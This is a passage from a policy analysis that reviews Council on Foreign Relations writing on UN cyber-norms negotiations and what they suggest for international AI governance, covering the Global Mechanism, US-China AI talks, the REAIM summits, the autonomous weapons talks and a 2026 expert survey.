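The task force wanted talks with China and Russia about the systems that control nuclear weapons. A government that finds an intruder in those systems cannot easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable them. If it fears losing its ability to retaliate, it has a reason to launch first. The task force therefore proposed limits on every kind of cyber operation against these systems, including espionage, which UN negotiators do not try to restrict. It also wanted states to separate nuclear from conventional command systems as far as possible. It told American policymakers to be prepared for the talks to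 fail, because earlier cooperation had come in friendlier times.

### The Global Mechanism and AI

The Global Mechanism has no end date, so it avoids the repeated renewals that Grigsby had criticised in the GGEs. It is a subsidiary body of the General Assembly and reports to the First Committee. Every UN member can take part, decisions require consensus, and a plenary meets each year. According to Devanny, the proposed date for a review is 2031.

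After an organisational meeting in March 2026, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador chaired the first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, used AI tools to prepare its published summary, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, and warns that it may contain errors. López confirmed Australia and Egypt as leaders of a thematic group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands as leaders of another on capacity building.

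Disputes over procedure continued. Nicaragua and Venezuela were among the states that wanted all members to elect or approve these leaders instead of leaving the choice to the chair. Some governments again objected to the accreditation of outside organisations, four years after Hurel's complaint. How humanitarian law applies to cyber operations also remained unsettled. On 22 July the Red Cross urged governments to develop a shared understanding of the question, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*.

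AI came up throughout the debate on threats. Speakers, including those from France, Japan and Brazil, described it as a "force multiplier" for attackers. It automates the search for software flaws, speeds up attacks, produces convincing phishing messages and deepfakes in bulk, and lets groups with few resources do more damage. Participants also asked the Mechanism not to duplicate other UN talks, such as those on AI governance. On that view, the Mechanism would deal with AI as a means of attack, while other UN forums worked on rules for the technology itself.

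Lewis thinks the 2015 norms need updating because they do not address AI or cloud computing. Governments had taken a different view in the first OEWG, where they agreed that the concern was the misuse of technologies, not the technologies themselves. Under that approach, the norm on critical infrastructure already covers an attack on a power grid, whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. The norm does less to address the growing number of people who could attempt such an attack, which speakers also described.

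Governments are supposed to turn such concerns into practical work in the thematic groups. According to UNIDIR, López sent a letter on 16 November 2026 with guiding questions for the groups and details of a pool of experts.

### *The Cyber Gap*

In September 2026 Segal returned to the threat from China with two co-authors from outside the program: Matthew Ferren, a former CFR fellow, and Rush Doshi, who directs CFR's China Strategy Initiative. Their paper, *The Cyber Gap*, argues that China has planted malware and kept dormant access in American water, energy, telecommunications and transport systems, giving it leverage in peacetime and a means of causing havoc in a war.

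The norm on critical infrastructure is poorly suited to dormant malware, which arguably does no damage until someone uses it. Lewis has suggested a new norm against planting such malware in peacetime, but he doesn't think a new UN agreement on norms is possible at present.

In their executive summary, Ferren and colleagues propose a strategy with four parts:

- *Visibility:* require major technology providers to share information about Chinese campaigns, and put sensors on the systems that control physical infrastructure.
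- *Costs:* disrupt Chinese operations and prepare sanctions, export controls and joint measures with allies.
- *Resilience:* make vendors liable for insecure products and set mandatory security standards for critical sectors.
- *Federal capacity:* rebuild the government's ability to carry out the rest.

Washington could do all of this without China's consent. The authors think AI has made the work more urgent because new models can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, although the same models can help secure software. They estimate that the United States leads China in AI by only months. Even if the United States carried out the whole strategy, they expect China to keep finding ways in, but at a much higher cost and with less damage from each intrusion.

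## 2023 to 2026: CFR writing on AI rules and what the cyber record adds

CFR fellows have written often about international rules for AI since 2023. None of the articles described below applies the experience of the GGEs or the OEWGs to AI, so any lesson for AI drawn from the cyber talks is a reader's inference rather than a finding of the program.

Not all of these authors belong to the program. Its web page lists four experts: Segal, Jim Baker, Kat Duffy and Tony Oweke. Jessica Brandt, Michael Horowitz and Chris McGuire also write about AI for CFR but are not listed.

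### Segal on cyber norms, AI and the 2024 strategy

Segal came closest to connecting cyber norms with AI rules in a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast about China. He called the UN norm on critical infrastructure "not very constraining". He paraphrased it more loosely than the 2015 text, as ruling out only interference in peacetime, and thought this left China room to defend its dormant malware. He pointed out that American officials had called such intrusions escalatory and dangerous but had not accused China of breaking a norm. Asked what the Biden administration should have done differently, he said it should have started talking to Beijing about cyber issues earlier. He mentioned in passing that the two governments had held a discussion on AI, but he drew no lesson from one subject for the other.

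Segal had worked on both subjects in government. He led the drafting of the State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy*, published in May 2024. Its central idea was "digital solidarity", which he explained in GovCIO Media & Research's *State Cyber Plan for Digital Solidarity Tackles Tech Diplomacy* as helping other countries build their digital systems, coming to their aid after an attack and improving their skills. He contrasted it with the "digital sovereignty" that many authoritarian governments promote. Digital solidarity is close to the approach that one camp in Washington had favoured in 2017, of starting with like-minded states.

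One of the strategy's four areas of action was responsible behaviour in cyberspace. Segal said AI governance became a priority when the department began to carry out the strategy, and he expected the Trump administration to drop that part. Because the strategy is a government text, it is an unreliable guide to his own opinions. He had to deal with comments from 18 other agencies, and recalled that at one point he could no longer remember why they were arguing over a word.

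### What CFR's experts expect by 2035

In July 2026 Brandt, Segal and two research associates, Jacob Wentz and Zoë Moore, published a survey, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. Segal and Moore work on digital and cyberspace policy, and Brandt and Wentz work on technology and national security. They collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June, 237 of which covered every section.

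Respondents used a slider to show how coherent they thought AI governance would be in 2035. A score of 100 meant that all major countries would follow common rules with enforcement mechanisms, while the other end meant that each would run its own competing framework. The mean answer was 32 and the median 29, and more than 80 percent of respondents chose a score below 50. Even an AI agreement like the OEWG report of 2021, which every UN member agreed to but which had no means of enforcement, would fall well short of 100.

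More than 70 percent of respondents thought a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, and more than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident would. The treaty result is nearly true by definition, since the scale defines coherence as common rules with enforcement. The accident result is more informative, but it concerns only what an accident would do if one happened. Brandt and Segal wrote in a shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, that over 70 percent considered an accident "the most likely trigger for change", which is a stronger claim than the published results support.

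The cyber record gives some reason to doubt that an accident would be enough. The WannaCry attack came a few weeks before the last session of the 2017 GGE, and the experts still failed to agree.

An opinion survey like this measures a group's expectations, which may be wrong. Brandt and Segal recruited respondents from CFR's members and from partner institutes abroad, and did not aim for a representative sample. Of those who gave their details, 84 percent were based in North America and 41 percent were 65 or older. Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East, and South and Southeast Asia each accounted for less than 1 percent. Seventy-three percent of respondents rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, compared with 39 percent for technical developments in AI.

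A surprising 43 percent of respondents thought a binding treaty would concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggested that these respondents might have had Cold War arms control in mind. They did not mention the UN's cyber negotiations.

### Oweke's case for the UN

Oweke is the program's research fellow on AI. Before joining CFR, he represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows their case firsthand and may be sympathetic to it.

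Oweke's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* discusses the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting that first took place in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. Writing before the Geneva meeting, Oweke argued that the Dialogue's value lies in its legitimacy, because only the UN gives every country a part in shaping the rules. Many governments feel that others designed the world's tax and debt arrangements without them and that such arrangements are painful to correct later. This time they want to be present before the rules are settled.

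He also described how the Dialogue could lead to law:

1. The meetings in Geneva and New York produce summaries.
2. Governments use the summaries in consultations to choose common priorities.
3. Those priorities feed into a review of the Compact, which he expects between October 2027 and August 2028.
4. At the review, governments could add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue or start a process towards an international legal instrument. They could also decide that the Dialogue has been ineffective and close it.

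In a companion article, *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, Oweke wrote that the UN could at minimum coordinate agreements on AI in areas such as health and warfare, and at most help enforceable legal instruments spread.

The cyber talks support Oweke's point about legitimacy. Gold valued the 2021 OEWG report in large part for its universal participation. But the talks never produced a legal instrument on state conduct, which Russia had wanted since 1998. Oweke cites a planned UN tax convention and a forum for indebted countries as precedents. He does not discuss the cyber negotiations, where UN members had the seats he wants for them but made few new rules.

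His examples of harm are cancer-detection systems that misdiagnose darker-skinned patients and automated lie detectors that may send asylum seekers back to danger. He could reply that rules on products like the cancer systems may be easier to agree on than rules on cyber weapons, because some governments think they need cyber weapons for their security, while none needs faulty cancer screening. Rules on the lie detectors are harder to agree on, since governments choose to use them.

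### Falling support for the military AI summits

Some governments have tried to make progress outside the UN. The Netherlands began a series of summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, and about sixty countries endorsed the closing documents that year and in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in early 2026, only thirty-five did, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Horowitz and Kahn reported these figures in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. Horowitz is a CFR fellow and Lauren Kahn works at Georgetown University, so this paper is not the program's work either.

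Horowitz and Kahn blame the drop mainly on politics, because governments unsure of their standing with Washington hesitate to sign principles that a great power might oppose. The documents require little, typically common-sense commitments such as using AI in line with international humanitarian law, and no one can enforce them. Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to continue anyway and not to worry much about whether the United States and China take part. Such a group could share good practice on testing and training, but it would not restrain those two countries, which lead in the technology.

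### Inference: consensus favours vague texts

Because the cyber talks required everyone's consent, they favoured wording open to several readings, such as the passages on humanitarian law in 2015 and binding obligations in 2021. A recent decision on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, fits this pattern. Governments had discussed these weapons for 13 years under a convention on conventional arms whose members also work by consensus, and Horowitz and Kahn called the pace "glacial". On 21 November 2026 the governments agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to draw up the text. Governments disagreed over whether it should be legally binding and left that undecided. The United States had proposed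 a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

The consensus rule may not be the main cause, though. RUSI attributes the thin OEWG report of 2025 to states' unwillingness to go beyond ideas they had already discussed. The REAIM documents suggest the same explanation, because they are also general even though no government can veto them. If governments do not want specific commitments, a different voting rule will not change that. But the consensus rule does allow the least willing government to set the limit for everyone, including those that would have accepted more.

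The November decision is also specific, since it includes a drafting task and a deadline. Whether the experts can settle the legal question by late 2028 will be a better test than the decision to begin.

### Inference: voluntary norms do little without costs for breaking them

The Council on Foreign Relations task force report (2022) has the most evidence on this point. The task force concluded that norms are better at uniting friends than at constraining adversaries. It cited the attacks on Ukraine's power grid and Russia's tolerance of ransomware gangs as breaches of norms the UN groups had endorsed.

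Washington tried to punish hackers. The Justice Department unsealed 24 indictments from 2014 to 2020, charging 93 foreigners with hacking on behalf of states, and the Treasury had issued 311 cyber-related sanctions by May 2021. The task force judged that these measures did not amount to significant punishment. These light penalties failed, but that does not show that heavy ones would succeed. The task force also thought America's dependence on digital systems made harsh retaliation risky.

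The best case for penalties is the 2015 US-China deal on commercial espionage. Segal said on the Hoover podcast that leaks about possible sanctions on someone "very, very high up" probably helped bring Beijing to the table. The security firm FireEye counted sixty intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. On that evidence, the task force thought the deal appeared to work for about a year, but Lewis wrote that it collapsed within months. It is unclear how much the deal achieved, because FireEye's count starts two and a half years before the two governments signed it. Segal also gave a less ambiguous example, in which China and Russia made what many people called a no-hacking agreement and, within weeks, each reported being hacked by the other.

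In May 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks. An earlier attempt in Geneva in 2024 achieved little. According to a 2026 Carnegie Endowment commentary, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls on chips. Members of the first GGE had also disagreed about what to discuss.

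McGuire expected the mismatch to continue. According to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026), he wrote shortly before the summit that Beijing worries mainly about falling further behind the United States, and much less about non-state groups having dangerous models. The title of his article includes the recommendation "targeted dialogue, maximum pressure".

Commentators disagree about whether the talks should cover American control over advanced chips, which looks like the obvious source of pressure if norms need penalties behind them. Writers for Carnegie reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026) argues for leaving export controls out of the talks altogether. It proposes a modest exchange of technical practices on shared problems such as cyber threats,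 the misuse of AI for weapons and unreliable systems, with no negotiated text.

Their proposal suggests that the inference has a limit. A government that learns how to stop criminals from misusing its models has its own reasons to use that knowledge, even without the threat of punishment. R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in unofficial US-China talks on AI and security, told Brookings (2026) that "mutual anxiety" about AI's effects unites the two countries. Punishment matters more where a government gains by breaking its promise, as when it plants malware in a rival's power grid.

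Who takes part in the talks also matters. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* criticises the choice of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead the American side, arguing that his department should not be setting technical norms for AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander want both countries to pair senior officials with technical experts. Segal has a related worry about China's cyber diplomacy, which is that he cannot tell from a Foreign Ministry document whether the army had any part in it.

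### Inference: the choice of forum decides who can block

The forums now discussing AI, like the GGE and the OEWG before them, differ in who can stop a text.

| Forum | Who takes part | Who can stop a text | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms convention talks on autonomous weapons | 127 member states | Any one of them | Drafting to begin, legal status undecided |
| UN General Assembly | 193 member states | No single state, if members vote | Available as an alternative for autonomous weapons |
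| REAIM summits | Governments that attend | No one, but each may decline to endorse | 35 endorsements |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Either one | Agreed in May 2026 |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | No one yet, since it has no negotiated text | First meeting held |

The membership figures come from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, which reports that many people want to move the autonomous weapons talks out of the arms convention so that more countries can take part. Moving them to the General Assembly would also take away the United States' and Russia's veto over the text, because the Assembly can vote, as it did to create the first OEWG.

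A majority of states could adopt a treaty with strong rules on autonomous weapons, but the main military powers could still ignore it, because a treaty binds only the states that join. Something milder happened at the REAIM summits, which produced a document that the United States and China could not block and did not endorse. The choice of forum therefore determines who can block a text but has much less effect on who follows it.

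Respondents to the CFR survey most often named a US-China agreement as the most likely catalyst for binding multilateral rules. Brandt and Segal considered such an agreement unlikely and noted that it would leave out most of the world, which the developing countries Oweke discusses want to avoid.

Governments do not have to negotiate the Global Dialogue's summaries, just as they did not have to negotiate the Chair's Summary that Lauber issued in 2021. If the review in 2027 or 2028 gives the Dialogue a negotiated outcome, as Oweke suggests it might, governments will then have to decide whether one of them can veto that outcome.

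### Where AI differs from cyber operations

The Paris Peace Forum, a French organisation that promotes international cooperation, was more hopeful in 2025 and treated cyber policy as a model for governing AI. There is some support for this view in the record of the cyber talks, where rivals who agreed on little else produced shared norms, kept talking through the war in Ukraine and built a permanent forum. AI diplomats could copy some of the talks' methods, such as separating an agreed text from a chairman's summary, but the talks are a much weaker model for restraining powerful states.

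The comparison also has limits. The 2022 task force argued that arms control cannot work in cyberspace because cyber weapons depend on hidden software flaws, so inspectors cannot count them. It also said that states develop these weapons quickly and in relative secrecy, and that many countries and some private groups have them or are building them, and use them constantly.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time, is different in some of these respects. It has depended on large clusters of specialised chips, and Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the American share of the world's cluster performance at about 75 percent in May 2025, with China second at 15 percent. Only a few governments would need to agree at first, and they could count some of the hardware. McGuire wrote in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 collection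 with Duffy and other colleagues, that a global framework to stop the spread of certain extremely advanced capabilities would be complicated but not impossible, given American dominance of AI infrastructure. In the same collection, Horowitz predicted that large binding agreements were unlikely in 2026, and the November decision on autonomous weapons was consistent with his prediction.

R Street's analysts doubt that anyone can verify an AI agreement, because AI has no equivalent of the naval tonnage that negotiators once counted. Counting chips would partly address this objection. It would help an inspector judge who can train a large model, but not what the model can do or how an army uses it.

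Private companies also matter far more in AI. Segal reports that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government put about $3.3 billion into nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. He argues that the leading companies understand the technology better than regulators do and could set safety standards before governments act. The heads of several leading companies joined the G7 leaders at their summit in June 2026. If AI talks shut out outside organisations, as the cyber groups tended to, they could exclude the people who know most about the systems under discussion. Many respondents to the CFR survey, however, feared that the companies would capture their regulators.

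Few actors can build frontier AI now, and the survey's respondents were split on whether that will last. Forty-six percent expected two or three actors to be able to build it in 2035, while 54 percent expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other groups. If it does spread, negotiators will face many of the conditions that led the task force to give up on arms control in cyberspace.
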